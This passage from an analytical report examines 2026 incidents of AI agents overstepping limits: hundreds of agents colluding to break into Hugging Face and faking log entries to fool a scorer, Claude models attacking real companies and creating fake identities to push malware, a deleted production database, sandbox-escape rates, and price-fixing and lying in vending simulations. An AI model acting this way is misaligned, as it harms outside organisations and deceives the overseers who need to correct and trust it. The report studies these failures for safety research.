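Taylor gives two reasons why this could happen. First, a model may seek power even when power doesn't help it reach its goal. It could pick up this tendency from reinforcement learning, or from the character it takes on after training on human writing. Second, a model's abilities are uneven. Models do especially well at tasks with a clear test of success, such as hacking, but can be poor at judging whether a particular step will help a larger plan.

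For example, an agent might decide that it ought to run a country's electricity supply. It breaks into the control systems and shuts down part of the grid. It has no workable plan for staying in control, so engineers soon remove it, but hospitals lose power in the meantime.

Taylor expects this danger to arrive earlier than the takeover that pessimists usually describe, because a misguided agent would not wait, as a rational one would, until it had a good chance of winning. Much of the philosophers' criticism does not apply to this danger, because it does not require power to be a sensible means to the agent's goal. It also complicates williawa's argument, since the poor judgement that prevents a successful takeover could also prompt a destructive attempt.

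Taylor's case depends on models having such tendencies, which is an empirical question. He mainly recommends more "option control", which means restricting what an AI can do. This would help whether the agent was scheming, confused or careless.

### When institutions are the weak point

Some sceptics think the main danger lies in institutions rather than in the AI agent. They can accept that AI will keep improving quickly and still think its effects will depend more on how people and organisations adapt.

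On this view, the remedy is to reform institutions and build societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, while accepting that some harm will occur.

Many of the incidents already described fit this view. PocketOS, for example, would have lost less if it had kept its backups separate from its live database, whatever the agent's motive. But exposure to risk can grow quickly even when organisations change slowly. A user can give an agent full access to a computer in seconds, while a company may need months to redesign its permissions and backups.

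Institutional failures also affect how much care developers take. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 risks over the next five years. The experts gave competition between developers or states the same severity rating as dangerous AI capabilities, 3.49 out of 5. If current practices continued, they estimated a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm from competition and a 21.5% chance from dangerous capabilities, with catastrophic harm meaning outcomes such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

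These are expert beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and they only partly support the institutional view. With practical safeguards in place, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell to 10% or less for competition but stayed above 10% for dangerous capabilities. Better institutions might therefore reduce the pressure to release unsafe systems but leave much of the danger from the systems themselves.

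Saeri and colleagues also found a mismatch in incentives, since the experts considered users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks but held developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. Resilience helps exposed people if recovery is possible. For example, separate backups can restore a deleted database, but they cannot make confidential records secret again after an agent has published them.

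## Whether AI systems knowingly cross limits to finish a task

Finding out what an agent knew when it did damage helps predict what it will do next, though backups are useful in any case. An agent that deletes a folder through a mistyped command needs better skills, and one that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is fictional needs better information. Neither improvement will stop an agent that knows it has no permission and carries on anyway.

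In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations during security tests. Investigators could read what the agents had written while they worked, which is much better evidence of what the agents knew than the damage alone. But an agent can know one relevant fact and miss another. It may realise that a company is real but assume that it has permission to attack, or know that it lacks permission without considering who could get hurt.

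### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began with a flawed test. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent had to retrieve a flag by exploiting a specific flaw in a program, and was told that any other method would count as a failure. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, which would have made the task impossible for many of the agents.

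OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all downloaded software through the same internal system, and some discovered that they could leave messages in it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for the safety research organisation Redwood Research. They found that by 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

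The agents could have passed the test without attacking anyone, because within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They hesitated to use this method because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts, the records of everything they did, to see how they had found the flag. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up any such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it and broke into Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how it worked.

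To study the agents' reasons, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
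| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason for about 60 of them was to learn about the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something worth sharing.

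The agents knew that breaking into Hugging Face went beyond their task. In the samples of 10 to 30 transcripts that investigators checked for this, agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and none concluded that the break-in was part of the exercise. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

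A few agents did hold back. One recognised another agent's activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it, while more than 90% of the agents on the message board were joining in. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of what it called huge ethical risks, but kept using stolen login details. A third asked the others whether it could email the owner of a restricted dataset to request access, and dropped the idea after one of them vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. So the models could recognise a limit and keep to it, which makes it harder to explain the rest of their conduct as ignorance.

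No agent tried to warn a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators' search found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting the problem wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some reported to the message board instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority.

The agents' loyalty to one another is hard to explain if each was pursuing its own task at all costs. Many shared discoveries that did nothing for their own score. Some volunteered for experiments that could crash their own run, so that the others could learn from the result. One worried about throwing away its very large remaining budget, but agreed to the sacrifice after other agents urged it to, reasoning that its own chances were probably close to zero. Many volunteers thought the same about their own chances because they had already seen the flag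 and expected the imaginary examiner to disqualify them, so they were often giving up less than it seems. A researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain some of the behaviour.

At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries, although every one the investigators found was a small and obvious test. In the cases they saw, the purpose was to fool the automated scorer. Agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks at both companies, but they rarely wrote about hiding from people. An agent that wants to fake its record presumably expects whoever reads the real one to object. This is further evidence that the agents knew they were breaking a rule, but the rule they had in mind was often about scoring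 rather than harm to Hugging Face.

### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July. They had agreed not to examine how training produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not run experiments on the unreleased model.

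OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. It allowed only thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published extracts are paraphrased. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed no other information important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but METR depends on good relations with developers. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

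A more serious weakness is that the researchers could not read most of the material themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. An analyst biased in the agents' favour would be more likely to miss admissions of wrongdoing than to invent them, and the published extracts contain several. The conclusion that the agents knew they were crossing limits is therefore fairly secure. It is less certain that the agents rarely tried to deceive people, because a sympathetic or dishonest analyst would report this even if it were false.

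### Three Claude models and three kinds of mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that six of those runs led to break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed, and added it in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

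The same outside partner built all four capture-the-flag exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth, and the models had made quite different errors.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it came across a real company with a nearly identical name. It broke in, downloaded users' data and deleted an account. In its reasoning, it described the website and the users as real but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network. The same company was also mistaken for the target in three other runs of the test.

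Claude Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation. It had read that someone at its fictional target would install a certain piece of software, so it tried to publish a malicious version in a public software library. Publishing required an account, which required an email address, and some email providers required a phone number. The model tried to find money, including cryptocurrency, to pay for a number before it found an email provider that required less information. Fifteen outside systems installed the software in the hour or so before the library removed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that examine new software. One firm's system leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database.

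The third model was an internal research model with abilities similar to those of Mythos 5. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet and ran many tests to check whether the internet was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica, and it broke into neighbouring systems that it took for other competitors' targets. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

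In July, Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model decided to stop, because it was the most recent of the three.

Both judgements relied heavily on the models' chains of thought, which may be incomplete. Verma and Tkeshelashvili give an example from the training of Mythos Preview, in which the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from a grader but did not write this in its scratchpad. Even an honest explanation may not identify the real cause of what a model does.

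### Changing the evidence in front of the model

One way to find out whether a stated belief matters is to change the evidence for it and see whether the model acts differently. In a *resampling* experiment, researchers return a model to an earlier point in a recorded run, edit what it has just seen, and let it continue from there many times. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its target was simulated, signs that the target was real should have made it attack less. Anthropic obtained these results:

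| Model | What the researchers added or changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the system was real | It acknowledged that the system might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but kept acting against outside systems about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | It never published the software by the original route, though in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to do so |
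| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | It engaged with the company's site 67% of the time, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | It engaged 23% of the time, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A forceful instruction that access was prohibited | It stopped completely |
| Research model | A fictional company name in place of the real one | It never stopped, compared with 5.5% of the time before |
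| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the system was real | It always stopped |

The results for Opus 4.7 fit its own account. It already thought the company was real, so more evidence of that made no difference, but evidence about permission did. It had hardly considered permission before, and in re-runs of key moments it questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorisation only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic interrupted it to ask whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of cases. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it did not. Asking itself one such question might have prevented the attack. Opus 4.7 acted recklessly, but without clearly knowing that it had broken a rule.

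The Mythos 5 results are more troubling. Strong hints that the target was real changed what the model wrote far more than what it did, so its stated belief that it was in a simulation can't have been the main reason the attack continued. But the model gave up its original plan once it could no longer doubt that the target was real. The belief seems to have had some effect, though the model needed very little evidence to hold it.

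The experiments removed most of the reassurance Anthropic had taken from the research model's decision to stop. When researchers replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. If each further set of ten actions had the same independent chance of ending the attack, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If instead the same tendency kept it going at each step, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

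These experiments have limits too. The edited evidence may look unnatural to the model, and in longer replays another Claude model invented the outside world's responses. The replays also began partway through a run, so some of the misconduct may be the model continuing what it had already started. Comparisons between versions of the evidence are more reliable than any single percentage.

### How a model argues itself into continuing

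Anthropic says Mythos 5 showed *biased reasoning*, meaning that it interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified what it was already doing. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing its software on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which was correct. When security firms' systems began installing the software, the model took those systems for scripted characters in the exercise.

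To measure the bias, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be real, but the model had clearly labelled only 1% of them that way during the run. For the period in which the research model deliberated about the same question, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%.

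Some of this gap may not be bias. The copies had not read the prompt, which said that there was no internet access, and it is reasonable to give some weight to what the organisers say about their own test. The change in the model's answers during the run is better evidence of bias. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% over the next couple of hundred actions, and to almost nothing by the time it published, even though the prompt had not changed and most of the new evidence suggested that its actions could affect real systems.

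In response to follow-up questions, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. When it had acknowledged possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% when asked why it was continuing. A 5% chance of attacking a real organisation is a good reason to stop and check, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

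Momentum seems to be part of the explanation. When researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The reminder lost much of its effect within three turns, and a real agent may work for hundreds of steps after reading its instructions.

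Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, one tool's output suggested that the model was representing them as real. The tools' output is sometimes fabricated, and Anthropic regards this result as weak evidence.

In September, it withdrew its July account of what the models had believed. It found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, so the withdrawal doesn't mean it now thinks the model was lying. A human comparison might be someone who buys a very cheap bicycle and takes care not to ask where it came from. The buyer doesn't exactly know that the bicycle is stolen, but this ignorance is deliberate and not much of an excuse.

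A model's biased reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor it. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's chain of thought for sabotage and extreme recklessness. These monitors would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's arguments led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

### Fake identities in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, disclosed another case in August. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October,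 gives the same figure for Mythos 5, the company's model.

AISI's figure is about one run in five, whereas Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 runs. The two figures are not comparable, because most of Anthropic's runs probably never reached the internet. AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet so they could download tools, and did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. Its result is closer to what happens when a capable agent with a hard task can easily reach other people's systems.

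In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes it telling a real maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." After a member of the public identified the code as malicious, the agent removed the evidence from the project's history and claimed to have included the code by accident, according to The Record. It also timed further fake endorsements to look like independent opinions. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

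Anthropic had found no attempts at concealment or at working with other agents in its own four incidents, but the same model did both at AISI. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up. A model's restraint in one set of incidents therefore does not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

The deception shows that the agent understood what a reviewer would object to. It doesn't prove that the agent thought the reviewer was real, since it might also have tried to fool a reviewer it believed was simulated. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

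In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) partly resolved this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the evaluation as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, as it had in the original incident, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in models from other companies.

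Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct in such experiments as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. One can object that the model is right about being in a simulation, but its argument is invalid and would also have led it to attack real people. The same objection applies to tests of later models, whose results so far are mixed. In simulations, Anthropic's newest models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, while AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model took them more often than its predecessors.

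### A lost database in ordinary work

All of these agents had instructions to hack something, so their behaviour may not predict how agents that book travel or repair software would act. Anthropic considers such severe behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack and Anthropic's products have extra safeguards.

The loss of PocketOS's database in April is useful evidence because the agent was doing routine coding. It had to find access that nobody had given it for the job, and then it chose to delete the storage volume instead of asking the user, so a mistyped command would not explain the deletion.

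It is much less clear what the agent knew, and its later confession doesn't settle the matter. It was working in a test environment and may have thought the deletion would affect only that environment. Resampling could help here too. If the agent read that the volume held the company's live data and still deleted it, ignorance would be a poor explanation.

In the same month, Anthropic wrote in its risk report that the model behind the agent, Claude Opus 4.6, sometimes took concerning actions to work around obstacles to a task, as Mythos Preview did. That fits what happened at PocketOS and makes it less likely that the incident was a freak accident. Ordinary work can evidently lead an agent to override limits to finish a task. We can't tell from the PocketOS case whether an agent has done so in full knowledge of the consequences.

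Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases as severe as the four break-ins. This offers some reassurance about the most serious kind of misconduct. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that destroyed its own user's files without contacting any outside system.

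### Bad set-ups, recklessness or other goals

In every test incident, the people running the test made a mistake, and some of these mistakes put pressure on the agent as well as giving it an opportunity. The clearest example is the fourth Claude incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, realised that the task was now impossible, and tried to give up, but the command for giving up did not work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into an outside system and read someone's personal information. It had almost never considered that the system might have nothing to do with the exercise.

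Anthropic replayed the research model's run with one change, an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if something in the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of its target disappearing. An impossible task with no way out was therefore a large part of the cause, at least for that model. Many everyday tasks put an agent in a similar position, because the user asks for a result without saying that an honest report of failure would be welcome.

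Faulty set-ups don't explain every incident. AISI had mistakenly made some of its tasks look impossible, but agents also crossed limits in runs where they had the instructions needed to succeed as intended. The OpenAI agents' instructions named the only permitted method. The incidents also came from several organisations with different set-ups. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two independent testing organisations disclosed new cases on the same day in August. AISI (2026) now treats alignment failures as a contributing cause of its own incident, separate from the security weaknesses it has since worked to fix.

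A sincere belief that everything was simulated can't explain the Hugging Face attack either, because those agents wrote that they were attacking real infrastructure outside their task. That explanation fits the research model's case best, though even that model leaned towards the conclusion that let it continue. Recklessness explains more of the evidence, because nearly all the agents, whatever they knew, gave finishing their task, or helping others to finish theirs, much more weight than the interests of the people affected.

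The Hugging Face attack also resembles the misguided plans that Taylor warned about. The agents organised themselves, divided up the work and broke into a well-defended company to defeat a check they had imagined. This fits poorly with the prediction that advanced AI will fail mainly by being inconsistent, because hundreds of agents pursued the same unwanted objective for days as a result of an error they shared.

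It is harder to judge whether any of the models had goals of their own. In the busiest hour of the attack, two-thirds of the agents sought login details or infrastructure that could be useful for many purposes, the sort of behaviour instrumental convergence predicts. But it also predicts that agents will try to keep running, and some deliberately risked ending their own runs. They were also open in their chains of thought about cheating. An agent with a secret long-term plan would have had good reason to be more careful, although a careful enough one would not have shown up in this evidence.

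The best candidate for a goal beyond the assigned task is helping one another. Nobody running the test had asked the agents to do this, and some put it ahead of their own success. It could be a habit from training in teamwork rather than a sign of malice. It still made the attack larger, because an agent that had no chance of passing its own test, and so no reason of its own to continue, kept working for the others.

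## Whether harmful actions become rarer faster than they become more serious

Agents crossed limits in several organisations' tests during 2026, but nobody can tell from a list of incidents whether the next model will do more damage than the last. Total harm depends on how many tasks people give to agents, how often a task leads to a harmful act, and how serious those acts are. Nearly all published measurements concern how often agents do harm. That rate has fallen in several tests since early 2026, though not in all, and Mythos 5 temporarily reversed the trend. The tests cover different behaviours in different situations, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

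### Destructive actions in coding work

In April 2026, Anthropic's main new worry about Mythos Preview was reckless action in pursuit of a user's goal, and it built two tests for this. In one, the model takes over a task already under way in a simulated live system. The task is hard to finish without side effects, time is short and no human is available to answer questions, so the model has a strong incentive to take a destructive step that nobody authorised. Another AI model invents the result of each command, so nothing real can break.

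The model can fail by being destructive, for example by disrupting other people's services, or by being ineffective, which means giving up before looking properly for a safe solution. Without the ineffective category, a model that refused every task would get a perfect score. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was destructive 0.3% of the time and ineffective another 0.5% of the time, a significant improvement on every earlier model it tested.

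Anthropic's text doesn't give the earlier models' percentages. Failure First, a third-party analysis of the system card, puts Opus 4.6 at 8.2% and Mythos Preview at 0.8%. It labels both figures as destructive actions, but more than half of Mythos Preview's 0.8% came from ineffectiveness, not destruction. These figures therefore show the drop in total failures, and the drop in destructive actions alone could be larger or smaller.

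For the other test, Anthropic collected real internal coding sessions in which a model had deleted files, stopped running jobs or forced through changes without permission. It cut off each session just before the destructive step and let Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview choose what to do next. Mythos Preview took destructive actions less often, but how much less often depended heavily on which model had produced the original session.

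In June, Anthropic improved this test for Mythos 5 by letting each model take up to eight actions instead of one and by averaging the results over sessions that several different models had produced. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was destructive about as often as Mythos Preview, and that both were destructive more often than Opus 4.8. The damage Mythos 5 caused also tended to spread further, for instance to a shared database instead of one person's code. Anthropic called this an apparent regression but added that destructive behaviour was still rare, with 1–2% of sessions flagged.

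These results are the most direct evidence that the rate and severity of harmful actions can move in opposite directions. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's rate of reckless actions as uniquely low, but says those actions tended to have "more dramatic unwanted consequences" than the actions of less capable models. Mythos 5's reckless actions had worse consequences than Mythos Preview's and were no rarer.

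### Mythos 5 breaks the trend

After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic built simulations of the incidents and ran eight models through them. One simulation is a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope, on a realistic but fake internet. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into someone else's system. Another simulation has nothing to do with security. It gives the model software and data tasks that it can't complete without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. Anthropic reports these results, listed roughly from the oldest model to the newest:

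| Model | Runs with severe harm in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, the rate of severe harm did not fall steadily with newer models. Mythos 5 did severe harm more than twice as often as Opus 4.8, a slightly older model. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did it much less often than Mythos 5, but no less often than Opus 4.6. If Anthropic ran each model 150 times, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 about one time in twenty, so the gap is only weak evidence that Opus 5 is worse.

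The sandbox results are much more encouraging. Among the Opus models, attempts to leave the sandbox fell from 56% to 15%, and Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight models, made none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try, but Anthropic's figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried more often. In a third simulation, a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight models attacked.

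A reader could therefore choose a simulation to support almost any view of the trend. Anthropic hesitates to rank its models by these results because they depend on details of the AI auditor that runs the simulations and tries to bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic also found that the same model can behave very differently depending on the situation when it placed Opus 5 partway through recorded incidents. Opus 5 declined to proceed essentially every time from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its attack, but almost always went ahead from the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its target's neighbours.

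An AISI test gave some warning before the incidents that Mythos 5 was unusual. AISI gave several models a partial record in which the model appeared to have started sabotaging AI safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It never started any sabotage itself, so AISI could not say how much the result meant for real use. The result fits the later finding that Mythos 5 had trouble stopping once it had begun.

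A newer test suggests a large improvement since then. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Two recent models with similarly low rates are better evidence of progress than one would be. But the comparison starts from an unusually reckless model, so the drop may look larger than it would if measured from Opus 4.8.

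### Breaking rules to meet a target

Far more people give their agents targets than ask them to hack anything. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (December 2025) introduced ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent will break legal or ethical rules to meet a performance target that is harmless in itself. For example, an agent that has to keep late deliveries below a certain level could alter the delivery records. The agent works in a sandbox where its changes to files persist from one step to the next.

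The benchmark has 40 scenarios in six professional fields, each in two versions. The *mandated* version explicitly instructs the agent to achieve the outcome. The *incentivised* version only puts the agent under pressure to meet a target, without suggesting any wrongdoing. Comparing the two helps distinguish agents that break rules on their own initiative from those that break them only when instructed to achieve a result, which may simply be too obedient.

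*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that many leading models broke the rules, and that some did worse in the incentivised version, devising unethical strategies without prompting. Better control of the instructions people write would not prevent such unprompted strategies. ODCV-Bench scores both the frequency and the severity of violations, so repeating it on each new model could show whether the two change together. The original results are a year old and predate every model in the table above.

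Vending-Bench, from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, offers a longer series of results. An agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, buying stock, setting prices and dealing with customers, and its score is the money it ends up with. In the competitive version, several agents sell at the same location and can email one another. They are told that only the most profitable agents may continue operating and that the others will be shut down. This is close to the fixed objective in the classical argument, because profit is the only goal the agents are given.

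| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices |
| Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices, but less often, and did none of the rest |
| Fable 5 | Started price-fixing, lied to a supplier and planned to make a competitor dependent on it |
| Opus 5 | Invented supplier bids, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds and broke 11 agreements |
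| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a minimum price, soon sold below it and broke 2 agreements |
| Kimi K3 | Broke 1 agreement |

The earliest of these models already traded ruthlessly. Futurism describes how Claude pushed the price of bottled water up to $3 and congratulated itself with "My pricing coordination worked!" It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post from May 2026, reported a marked improvement after a worsening trend since Opus 4.6, but the improvement didn't last.

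Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, came out in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Some of the collusion may have happened because Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. But Anthropic says that even after allowing for this, Fable 5 colluded at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8.

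Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then did it anyway, describing the plan as market stabilisation. It refused to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure, so its pursuit of profit did not override all of its ethical limits.

The newest results, from August, are from a simulated vending competition between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and broke by far the most agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* calls the balance a record but stresses that a simulation doesn't prove the model would act the same way in a real business.

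The well-behaved Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7, but cheating may not explain the difference. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 wrote so much reasoning at its highest setting that it kept running out of working memory, and it did much better at a lower setting. GPT-5.5 is also a possible counterexample to the idea that cheating makes an agent more profitable. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports Sam Altman as saying that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman runs OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, so he had an interest in publicizing this result.

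### Comparisons between developers

The ranking of developers also depends on the test. Petri is an open-source tool for automated audits like the ones that changed Leike's mind. Meridian Labs and AISI ran it on models from several companies, using 173 starting scenarios and judge models from three developers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 and other recent Claude models shared first place on almost every measure.

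*UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, from Constellation Research, reports that the same model, Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI catalogued in its hacking challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Red Sky Alliance, AISI warns that 19 is a count and not a rate, because the models did not all have the same number of runs and one run could contain several actions.

Counting runs gives a fairer comparison. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol's single case is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 15%. The difference between the two models is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

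Petri's scenarios have no real tools, so they are weak evidence of what a model does several hours into a hard task. AISI's challenge tests this, but covers only one kind of work. Neither shows that one company has permanently better methods. In later simulations, GPT-6 Astra did worse than OpenAI's earlier models, while Anthropic's newest models did better than Mythos 5.

### How much growth would cancel the improvement

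Growth in uses and severity cancels a fall in the rate once it reaches the same factor, so the rates in each test give a break-even point:

| Test | Models | Change in rate | Growth in uses × severity that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated live system, all failures | Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 8.2% to 0.8% | About 10-fold |
| Weakened sandbox | Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 | 39% to 3.1% | About 13-fold |
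| Attempts to leave the sandbox | Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 | 56% to 15% | About 4-fold |
| Hacking exercise | Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | 82% to 33% | About 2.5-fold |
| Hacking exercise | Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1 | 21% to 33% | None, because the rate rose |

The top row includes ineffectiveness, which does no direct harm. If every failure by Opus 4.6 had been destructive, the rate of destruction would have fallen from 8.2% to 0.3%, and the break-even point would be about 27-fold. If destructive failures had made up only one percentage point of that 8.2%, the break-even point would be about threefold.

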